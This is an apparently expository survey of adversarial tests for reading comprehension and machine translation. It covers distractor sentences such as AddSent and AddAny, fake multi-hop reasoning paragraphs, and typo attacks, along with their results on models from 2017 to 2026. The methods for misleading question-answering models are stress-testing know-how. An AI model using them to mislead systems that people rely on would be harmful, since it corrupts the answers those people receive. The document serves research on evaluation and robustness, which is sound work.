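# Automated and hand-built adversarial tests for reading comprehension and machine translation

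## How reading comprehension and translation systems are tested

Reading comprehension and machine translation are long-standing tasks in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language. A reading comprehension system uses a given passage to answer a question, and a machine translation system translates text from one language into another. Researchers usually measure progress on either task by a system's average score on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training.

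A system can get a high average score by using a shortcut that works on most of the examples, yet still fail on inputs that any competent reader would handle. In an adversarial test, a person or a program chooses or alters inputs to make systems fail while keeping the correct output clear to a competent person.

### The two tasks

Much of the early work on reading comprehension used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water vapor that has condensed and "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Every answer in SQuAD is a span, an unbroken run of words in the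 paragraph, and this form of the task is called extractive reading comprehension.

Translation is harder to score than SQuAD because many different outputs can be right. For example, "We don't speak Italian" and "We do not speak Italian" are equally good translations of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano". *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives a faulty translation of the same sentence, "I don't speak Spanish!", with an illustrative score of 25%. (WMT is the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for the programs that score them.) The faulty translation is fluent English but gets both the speaker and the language wrong.

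### Scoring an answer

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match gives credit only when the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers that people supplied. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", treats each answer as an unordered bag of words, and combines precision (the share of the system's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the system found):

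$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". The reference has four words, not counting the article. Both of the system's words are among them, so precision is 1, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the score for the whole test set is the average over questions. Minor disagreements like this explain most of the gap between the human scores Rajpurkar and colleagues measured on the original test set, 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1.

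F1 is still only a count of words. An answer of "in 1881" where the reference has "in 1880" earns 0.5 for the preposition.

### Scoring a translation

BLEU, the standard translation score for most of the period since 2002, also counts overlap with a human reference translation. It uses n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four, $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and

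$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $BP$, the brevity penalty, drops below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. The Italian example shows the weakness. Against "We don't speak Italian", the wrong output "I don't speak Spanish" matches two of its four single words and one of its three two-word runs. The correct output "We do not speak Italian" matches three of five single words but only one of four two-word runs, so on two-word runs the wrong translation comes out ahead. Neither has a matching three-word run, which makes BLEU zero for both unless the software smooths the counts. This is one reason why researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set and seldom trust it for a single sentence. A related score, chrF, compares runs of characters, so that it gives some credit for a different inflection of the right word.

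Learned metrics replace counting matching words with a model trained on human ratings. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) argued that modern systems translate too freely for word matching to track quality. COMET uses a pretrained multilingual language model to turn the source, the system's output and the reference each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. In the main version, a small network predicts a human rater's score from the output and reference vectors, together with the products and differences between the output vector and each of the other two. Another version learns from pairs of translations that people have ranked. On English-to-German data from 2019, Rei and colleagues measured how closely each metric's ordering of pairs of translations matched people's, on a scale from −1 to 1. BLEU scored 0.248 and the ranking version of COMET scored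 0.427.

Quality estimation scores a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. This is useful for adversarial tests because a newly written or altered text has no human translation until somebody pays for one. Even the organisers of the main competition now economise on references. WMT (2026) planned them for only some of its languages, and these are machine translations that people have corrected or that programs have selected and checked. COMETKiwi is the quality-estimation version of COMET. More recent work often prompts a large language model to grade the translation, and Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters do this competitively.

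WMT checks these scores against human ratings each year. The table gives the 2025 results from Lavie and colleagues and the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces. "System" means agreement on which translation system is better overall, and "segment" means agreement on individual passages. The segment measure changed between the two years, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

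| Metric | Needs a reference | 2025 system | 2025 segment | 2026 system | 2026 segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | yes | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026) | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.920 | 0.735 |

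In 2025, language models were the best judges of whole systems but did worse than plain character overlap on individual passages. By 2026 they led on both. COMETKiwi-22 looks weak throughout. Lavie and colleagues ran a control metric that scored only the source text, so it couldn't distinguish one system's output from another's. It scored 0.509 at system level, barely below COMETKiwi's 0.526. The 2025 test used long passages chosen for their difficulty, which may partly explain this, but adversarial tests also use difficult passages. Developers have started to move away from the older learned metrics. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere replaced them with a language-model judge that works without references, saying the older metrics no longer track human evaluation well.

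### From standard to adversarial accuracy

Adversarial evaluation is older than the systems that made it popular. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, proposed splitting evaluation into roles. One researcher selects real sentences that show some phenomenon, and another corrupts them, either by hand, as a linguist would, or with a program. The model is then given each real sentence next to its corrupted version and scored on how often it identifies the fake. Smith noted that the corruption must actually damage the sentence. If it merely swaps a common word for another of the same kind, the test measures nothing, because no model can do better than chance.

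Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave the version that later work on question answering took up. Write an example as $x = (p, q, a)$, where $p$ is a passage, $q$ a question and $a$ the correct answer, and let $v(x, f)$ be the F1 score of model $f$ on that example. Standard accuracy is the average over the $N$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of the test set:

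$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v(x_i, f)$$

An adversary $A$ is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model, and returns an altered example $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the alteration:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v(A(x_i, f), f)$$

If a system scores 1, 1, 0.67 and 0 on four questions, its standard accuracy is about 0.67. If it scores 1, 0, 0 and 0 on the altered versions, its adversarial accuracy is 0.25.

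The second number is meaningful only if the altered example is valid, so that a person who reads $p'$ would still accept $a'$ as the answer to $q'$. Otherwise, an adversary could make the system fail by deleting the answer from the passage. The altered example must also stay close to the original in some sense. If the adversary could swap in an unrelated, harder example, the drop would no longer show that the alteration caused the failure.

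### Why text is different from images

The technique came from computer vision, where an adversary can easily make a classifier change its label by adding noise to a photograph that no person can see. Text has no equivalent of this noise, because readers notice a changed word. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences, as there is for two images. Even a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "he's very adversarial" and "he's very friendly". Only one word differs, but a translation system that produces a completely different output for the second sentence is working correctly.

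An adversary can therefore attack a text system in one of two ways. The first is to keep the meaning of the input and try to change the output. For example, Michel and colleagues changed the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") to "Puorquoi faire cela ?". A French reader can still understand the question, so a system whose translation becomes much worse is oversensitive, meaning that it changes its output when the meaning of the input has not changed.

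An adversary can also change the meaning of a text and look for cases where the system's output stays the same. Jia and Liang compared "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Only the first answers the question of where Tesla moved in 1880. A system that answers "Chicago" based on the second is overstable, meaning that it accepts a sentence with a different meaning because most of the words match. Their experiment tested for this failure by adding distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs.

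Oversensitivity and overstability are opposite failures. A system that gave the same output for every input would never be oversensitive but would be as overstable as possible, so a system's good result on typos is little evidence of how it handles distractors.

For translation, Michel and colleagues turned the two conditions into a measurement. An adversarial input should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity between the original and the altered source, from 0 to 1, and let $d_{\text{tgt}}$ be the relative fall in the translation's score against the original reference. The attack counts as a success when

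$$s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1$$

which is to say, when the output has lost more than the input did. Say an edit leaves the source 0.9 similar and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a relative fall of 0.4. The sum is 1.3 and the attack succeeds. With the same fall but a source only 0.5 similar, the sum is 0.9, and the system may simply have translated a different sentence. People can supply the similarity ratings, and where that costs too much a metric such as chrF can stand in for them.

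### What the adversary knows about the model

Adversaries also differ in how much access to the model they need. With white-box access, the adversary can inspect the model's internals and in particular compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the model's error would change if the numbers representing the input changed slightly. A translation model represents each word as a vector. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector of the word now at position $i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ that of a candidate replacement, then

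$$(\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{w}_i)^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

estimates how much the swap would raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, a quantity that grows as the model becomes more likely to make mistakes. The adversary can rank every word in the vocabulary this way without running the model once per candidate.

An adversary with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The output may be only the final answer, or it may also include the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. These probabilities make the search easier because the adversary can tell when an edit has made the right answer less probable, even if the model still chooses it.

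Some adversaries need no model. They rely on a general guess about what systems get wrong, as a linguist can when writing difficult sentences from knowledge of two languages. This difference affects how to interpret the results. An adversary that adapts to one model will usually lower that model's score further, but each system is then tested on its own set of items, which may not transfer, meaning they may not be difficult for other systems. A fixed set made without a model tests every system on the same items.

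### Scale, coverage and control

Three properties describe what a test-making method can deliver. Scale is the number of test items the method produces and what they cost. Coverage is the number of phenomena the items test, where a phenomenon is one identifiable feature of language, such as negation or subject-verb agreement. Single-phenomenon control means building each item so that a failure can be traced to one phenomenon.

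A program can generate thousands of test items with little human effort, but it makes only the changes its rules or search method allow, and the failures it finds may have no clear linguistic cause. An expert can write each item to test one chosen difficulty, including subtle phenomena that are hard to express as a rule, but writing them takes time and skill, so the set stays small.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) objected that Jia and Liang's automatic method could not be used to evaluate one phenomenon at a time. They noted that a hand-written English-French challenge set allowed this but required people to construct the examples. They tried to combine scale and control by using programs to generate separate stress tests for each type of error.

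## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang tested for overstability by adding one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph without changing the question or the correct answer. In one example, the paragraph reports that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a neural network from 2016, answered "John Elway". When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

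A distractor is a sentence added to the passage. It can share many words with the question, but it must not contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang put the distractor at the end of the paragraph because readers expect the first sentence to state the topic, and a sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. They called the choice somewhat arbitrary, but it mattered a great deal once researchers started training systems on distractors.

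### How AddSent builds a distractor

AddSent, the main method, has four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The first step alters the question so that a statement built from it cannot answer the original. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with nearby words in GloVe, a set of vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. For example, changing "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign" gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program can't replace any words, it returns the example unchanged.

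The second step supplies a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. For a person, it is always "Jeff Dean". The real answer to the ABC question is a proper noun that the language software did not recognise as any kind of name, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

In the third step, one of about 50 hand-written rules combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The rule for questions of the form "what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]" produces "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". Here it produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

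The rules don't cover everything and the parser makes mistakes, so many of these sentences are clumsy or ungrammatical. In the fourth step, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, independently repair each sentence. Three more workers then remove any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent runs the system under test on each remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

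Five editors and three checkers worked on each of the distractors that Jia and Liang described as automatically generated. Programs drafted the sentences, but people did much of the quality control, which limits the method's scale. When Jia and Liang later wanted a distractor for every example in SQuAD's training set, they found the full procedure too expensive and used only the first three steps.

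### Distractors without a model, and without grammar

AddSent needs black-box access to the system because it compares the system's answers across several versions of the distractor. A variant called AddOneSent adds one of the human-approved sentences at random, so it needs no access and every system gets the same test.

AddAny needs more access to the system than AddSent does, and it ignores grammar. It starts with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common English words and revises them one position at a time. For each position, the program tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, then keeps the one that lowers the system's performance the most. A ten-word question gives up to 30 candidates for each of the ten positions, or up to 300 queries to the system per pass. The program makes up to six passes. If three are not enough, it adds four new random starting sequences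 and searches from all of them at once.

To measure damage, AddAny uses the probabilities that the system assigns to every possible answer. For a passage $p$, an added sequence $s$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$, it tries to minimise the expected F1 score:

$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid p + s, q)\; F_1(\hat{a}, a)$$

This number can fall even if the system's answer stays the same. The search stops as soon as the system's answer shares no words with the correct one.

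The results are meaningless strings of question words. A last variant, AddCommon, runs the same search without the question words, to test whether ordinary words unrelated to the question are enough to distract a system. The table shows average F1 on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set for four systems (BiDAF and another network called Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble of several copies).

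| Method | What it adds | What it needs from the system | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | 75.7 |
| AddSent | the worst of several approved sentences | final answers | 31.3 |
| AddOneSent | one approved sentence, at random | nothing | 43.4 |
| AddAny | ten words, including question words | answer probabilities | 6.7 |
| AddCommon | ten common words | answer probabilities | 46.1 |

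### What the 2017 systems got wrong

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more published systems that they had not used to develop the method. Across all sixteen systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The best, a version of Mnemonic Reader, scored 46.6. Jia and Liang suspected that it did better because one of its layers relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, which could help it find all the evidence for the correct answer.

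People also scored lower on the altered paragraphs, with F1 falling from 92.6 on the original examples to 79.5 on AddSent. Most of this drop comes from how AddSent chooses its sentences, not from distractors confusing competent readers, which would be a serious objection to the test. Three workers answered each version of a question, and the majority answer counted. AddSent then kept the worst result from up to five versions. If a group of three has a 5% chance of an ordinary slip, the chance that at least one of five groups slips is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, even if the distractors have no effect. People scored 89.2 on AddOneSent, which does not select the worst case.

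The same selection also lowers the systems' scores, so AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison for them too. The sixteen systems averaged 46.6 on it, a loss of about 29 points, compared with 3.4 for people. The systems' loss is smaller than in the headline result but still very large.

The distractors caused most of the loss. Jia and Liang examined the questions that the four main systems had answered exactly right before the alteration and wrong after it. In 96.6% of these failures, the system's answer came from the added sentence. For people the figure was 27.3%, so the distractor did not cause most of their errors. The distractors were mostly sound. Jia and Liang checked 100 failures by the BiDAF ensemble by hand and found seven minor grammar errors and one invalid sentence, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and so left the meaning unchanged.

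They also counted the types of changes in the distractors from those 100 failures. A name had changed in 75, a number or date had changed in 17, and an antonym had replaced a word in 33. Crowdworkers had made other changes in seven. For example, for the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the system answered "corruption".

These counts add up to more than 100 because many distractors contain several changes. In the ABC example, a system that answers "Central Park" may have missed the change from ABC to NBC, the change from domestic to foreign, or both. The counts don't measure how often each kind of change causes a failure. AddSent therefore has little single-phenomenon control. It shows clearly that a system relies on matching words, but provides much less evidence about which differences in meaning the system fails to notice.

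Two patterns in the systems' successes fit the word-matching explanation. Systems did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. The question shared four consecutive words with the paragraph in 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Systems also did better on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word, which can remove most of the distracting sentence's resemblance to a short question but leaves many matching words when the question is long.

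AddSent distractors transfer between systems much better than AddAny distractors. Jia and Liang built distractors against each of the four main systems and tried them on the other three. AddSent distractors left the targeted system with an average F1 of 31.3 and the other systems with 36.1. For AddAny, the figures were 6.7 and 51.0. AddAny's gibberish exploits quirks of one trained network, so a different network loses perhaps 25 points where the target loses 69. AddSent's sentences exploit a weakness all four systems shared. AddSent is therefore better evidence of how systems of that period processed text, even though AddAny produced the lower score.

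### Training on distractors

One remedy is to include distractors in the training data. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on the original SQuAD examples and an unrepaired AddSent distractor for each. The model's F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its 75.1 on ordinary questions.

AddSentMod changes two superficial details of AddSent. It puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and uses a different list of fake answers, so that "Jeff Dean" becomes "Charles Babbage". The retrained BiDAF scored only 39.2 on this version, barely better than the 34.3 of a BiDAF trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a couple of dozen fixed answers, which works well against AddSent but has little to do with understanding the paragraph.

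Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, replied that the training data had been too uniform. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It also draws each fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type, so that no position and no name marks a sentence as fake. They trained a newer version of BiDAF on three sets of data, with distractors in a fifth of the examples where they used any, and reported these F1 scores:

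| Training data | No distractor | At the end (AddSent) | At the start | Random place | At the start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The second row shows that Jia and Liang's finding also holds for a stronger system, and the third shows that training on more varied distractors fixes the problem. The distractor's position was a more important cue than its fake answer. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the AddSent-trained system's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by five more. A system trained with random positions but a fixed list of fake answers lost only about four points when the list changed.

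Word vectors are poor at telling antonyms apart, because words like "domestic" and "foreign" appear in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal gave the system an extra input that marks whether each word in the question or passage has a synonym or antonym in the other. This input alone raised F1 on AddSent only from 42.5 to 44.6, but F1 reached 78.9 when it was combined with the varied training data. In a third of the remaining errors, the system still took its answer from the distractor. Most of the others were on questions it had also got wrong without a distractor.

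All the tests in this exchange use distractors written by the same method, so the 77 points show that the system resists AddSent sentences in any position and with any name, but not that it would resist distractors written another way.

*Power in Numbers* (2024) found that adding one sentence halved the score of ELECTRA-Small, a small language model pretrained on large amounts of general text before being trained on SQuAD. Training with four or five distractors per example made the model robust on every test set except the one with a single distractor at the start of the paragraph.

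*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that the larger of two models from the same family lost less accuracy to distracting sentences. The 14-million-parameter model had an exact-match score of 78.2 on SQuAD and 54.0 on AddSent, while the 110-million-parameter model scored 85.5 and 68.9. Training on AddSent distractors raised the smaller model's AddSent score to 66.6 but lowered its SQuAD score to 62.9. The same training raised both of the larger model's scores, to 90.0 on SQuAD and 88.4 on AddSent.

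These last two numbers probably overstate performance. The distractors in training and testing came from the same method, and BiDAF too had seemed to resist distractors under that condition. Jia and Liang had also made their repaired distractors from SQuAD's development questions, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh used that development set for their test without distractors. Some passages may therefore have appeared in both training and testing.

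### Plausible but wrong chains of reasoning

Large language models answer questions from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, usually without training on the dataset, so they have less opportunity to learn its shortcuts. The older kind of distractor works badly on them. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried AddDoc, a 2019 method that adds whole paragraphs with words similar to the question's. AddDoc had been the most successful attack on systems trained on HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 without the added paragraphs and 51.7 with them, and Mixtral scored 58.0 both times.

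Bhuiya and colleagues suspected that these models had a subtler weakness and built distractors that imitate the reasoning as well as the words. One HotpotQA question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. Answering it takes two steps, or hops, because the model has to find the arena and then its capacity. Their method works on a version of the question that people have already split into two sub-questions.

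A program first identifies what each sub-question asks for, which here is the arena. It then replaces a detail that modifies something else. In this case the detail is "home", and a language model generates "playoff" as a possible replacement. If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same kind. Filters reject replacements that are too close in meaning to the original or that make the sentence improbable.

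GPT-4 then writes two linked paragraphs for the altered question. The first places the Maineiacs' playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second gives that arena's capacity as 4,500. Each fake paragraph replaces one of the eight irrelevant paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies alongside the two useful ones, so the text doesn't get longer. A model that overlooks the word "home" can follow the fake paragraphs to the wrong answer without meeting a contradiction.

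GPT-4 itself made this kind of mistake. Asked who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway, it correctly answered "Adam Dawes" from the original paragraphs. After Bhuiya and colleagues added paragraphs about a 1983 Atari game and its 2003 remake, it named that remake's fictional creator instead.

Every model tested lost accuracy. Averaged over the test settings, GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 F1 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time, fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four, on a sample of only 250 questions. The three open models lost more when the fake paragraphs formed a connected chain than when they came from unrelated questions. Llama-2-13B, for example, lost 15 points with connected paragraphs and 7 with unrelated ones. This suggests that the false reasoning did harm in addition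 to that caused by similar wording. GPT-3.5 showed no such difference.

The evidence that people can answer these questions is weaker than Jia and Liang's. Bhuiya and colleagues checked 232 of the distractor sets by hand and discarded 13 that contained contradictions. They also gave 49 questions to five educated volunteers, who saw only the relevant lines of the real and fake paragraphs. The volunteers, some of whom called the task "a bit tricky", averaged 70.6% correct, and a score based on agreement among the five was 84.6%. Bhuiya and colleagues noted that this agrees with published human results on HotpotQA. But the volunteers did not answer the same questions without the fake lines, so nobody knows how much of the 15% shortfall the distractors caused.

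### How large the effect is in 2026

A plain distractor in the style of AddSent now has almost no effect when the correct passage is also present. The closest present-day test is in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 959 multiple-choice questions. For example, when a question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, the distractor is a true sentence that gives the wage on January 1, 2016. As in AddSent, the distractors resemble an answer and contradict nothing, but they concern a different time, place or entity.

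Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer correctly without a passage. The models switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases when given only the distractor. OLMo-2-13B did so in 72.8% of cases, and the other five models averaged 20.6%. When the prompt also contained a sentence with the correct answer, the rate fell to 0.9%.

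These results are much better than those from 2017, although the test is easier than AddSent. The models could already answer the questions without the passages, which gave them a second way to reject the distractor. Each passage was also a single sentence that explicitly stated its date, place or subject, which real documents often don't do.

Wang and colleagues also tried false sentences, which assign the 2016 wage to 2015. Alone, these produced the wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. Together with the correct sentence, they did so in 21.0% of cases, with a rate of 38.1% when the false sentence came first and 3.9% when it came second. This test measures something different from AddSent, for which Jia and Liang excluded distractors that contradict the correct answer, because a reader who has only the text cannot tell which of two contradictory sentences to believe. A model that picks the false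 sentence may accept claims too readily, but it has not misread the text.

Longer distractors written by a language model still lower scores substantially. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven existing datasets, including three in which a language model answers questions from documents retrieved by a search program. For the hardest condition, a language model wrote texts that resemble the question but do not help answer it. The table shows scores without a distractor and with one of these texts.

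| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on two of the datasets and almost nothing on the third. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the pattern was nearly reversed. A model's average accuracy therefore did not predict its robustness. The loss ranged from under two points to more than fifty, so no single number describes it.

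Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is the relative drop in one 8-billion-parameter model's average score across all eleven datasets, which also include mathematics and the use of software tools. The average is a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down almost by itself, and this model scored 0.8 on one of the tool tasks. Lee and colleagues describe their filter as a way to remove distractors that might help the model, whereas Jia and Liang's checkers looked for distractors that make the original answer wrong. Some of the largest losses may include cases of that second kind.

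Lee and colleagues found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning got longer. Models that could use search tools and calculators also did worse on these tests than the same models without them, although the tools had helped when there was no distractor.

The models tested in both studies are smaller or older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help word some of the passages, and used both it and Claude Opus 5.5 to check the questions for mistakes, but they didn't test either of these recent models. It is not known how much a hard distractor would lower the scores of the current leading models, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are a reason not to assume that it would have no effect.

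### Text that has nothing to do with the question

In 2017, AddCommon used irrelevant words to lower systems' scores, but only after a search for the most damaging ones. Some language models do worse even when the irrelevant text is chosen at random. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gave Google's Gemma 2 9B short texts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. Adding up to five random Wikipedia sentences sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

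Lepori and colleagues argue that distractors lower accuracy by delaying the model's interpretation of ambiguous words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the words of the question take in information from earlier words mostly in the middle layers. If "bank" has not been resolved to mean a riverbank by then, the question takes in an incomplete interpretation. Accuracy recovered when Lepori and colleagues blocked the model from using the distractors in the early layers, but blocking them in the later layers made no difference.

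Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model responsible for the effect of distracting sentences in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They measured how a preceding sentence changes the score that a model gives to "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". The score is on a logarithmic scale, and the model then converts it into a probability.

| Preceding sentence | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
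|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A sentence about computers did nearly as much harm as a false statement about the capital. The sentence about France, which looks most like an AddSent distractor, helped, presumably because it shows the model what kind of answer to give. This was a single example in models that complete text and were not trained to follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to chat models. Still, it suggests one reason the old distractors have become less effective.

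Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the harm from irrelevant text to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model produces its answer. These heads attend partly to the irrelevant text and contribute less support for the correct answer. Preventing roughly ten heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy in five open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. The models mostly kept their ability to use helpful passages, which depends on other heads.

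Irrelevant text lowers the scores of some of the stronger models only slightly, but size alone does not make a model robust. When Lee and colleagues added random documents in place of hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost three points or fewer on each of the three retrieval datasets. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has more than 100 billion parameters, fell from 70.0 to 41.0 on MultihopRAG.

### Recent attempts at a remedy

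The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Wang and colleagues instructed their six models to answer only from passages that apply to the question, and otherwise to choose the option "insufficient information". With only the distractor present, wrong answers fell by about half, from 29.3% to 15.1%. Correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now chose "insufficient information" most of the time, as instructed. But the instruction also lowered accuracy, from 98.8% to 93.8%, when the correct sentence appeared next to the distractor.

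The models have difficulty partly because they often fail to detect the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked them separately whether the distractor applied to the question, the models correctly answered "no" in only 62.4% of cases. Even in those cases, they gave the distractor's answer to the original question 20.3% of the time.

Training on distractors has produced mixed results for language models too. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a dataset with several kinds of distractor. Training the model to imitate correct answers made it worse on all three retrieval datasets. Reinforcement learning with a reward for picking out useful information during reasoning worked better, but against hard distractors it added only three or four points on each dataset, such as a rise from 17.5 to 20.5 on MuSiQue.

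A third approach checks the documents before they reach the language model. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, trained a small classifier to recognise sets of retrieved documents that contain a distractor. They trained it only on documents in which a wrong answer replaces the correct one. They also tested it on documents that negate the correct statement and on documents that describe a different subject, which is close to what AddSent produces. They report accuracy up to 69.4 percentage points higher than that of an unmodified language model.

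That figure counts refusals as correct. When the classifier detects a distractor, the system refuses to answer, and Won and colleagues accept this as the right response even though one of the documents contains the answer. This may well be the safer policy in a hospital. But in Jia and Liang's test, a system that refused every paragraph with a distractor would score zero, because people can answer those questions.

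## A hand-written challenge set for English-French translation

Long before Jia and Liang's experiment, translation researchers were writing collections of test sentences by hand, each designed to test one known difficulty. This let them isolate a single difficulty, which AddSent does not allow.

### Test suites and Winograd schemas

Developers of translation software called these collections test suites. King and Falkedal (1990), in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, suggested that one list of sentences could cover the constructions of the source language and another could focus on where the two languages differ. They also wanted evaluators to base the sentences they chose on real text. Heid and Hildenbrand (1991), in *Some practical experience with the use of test suites*, described using them to evaluate the French-German version of SYSTRAN, an early commercial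 translation system. By 1993 the TSNLP project was working on test suites for language software in general, and Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1993), in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, considered what it could offer translation.

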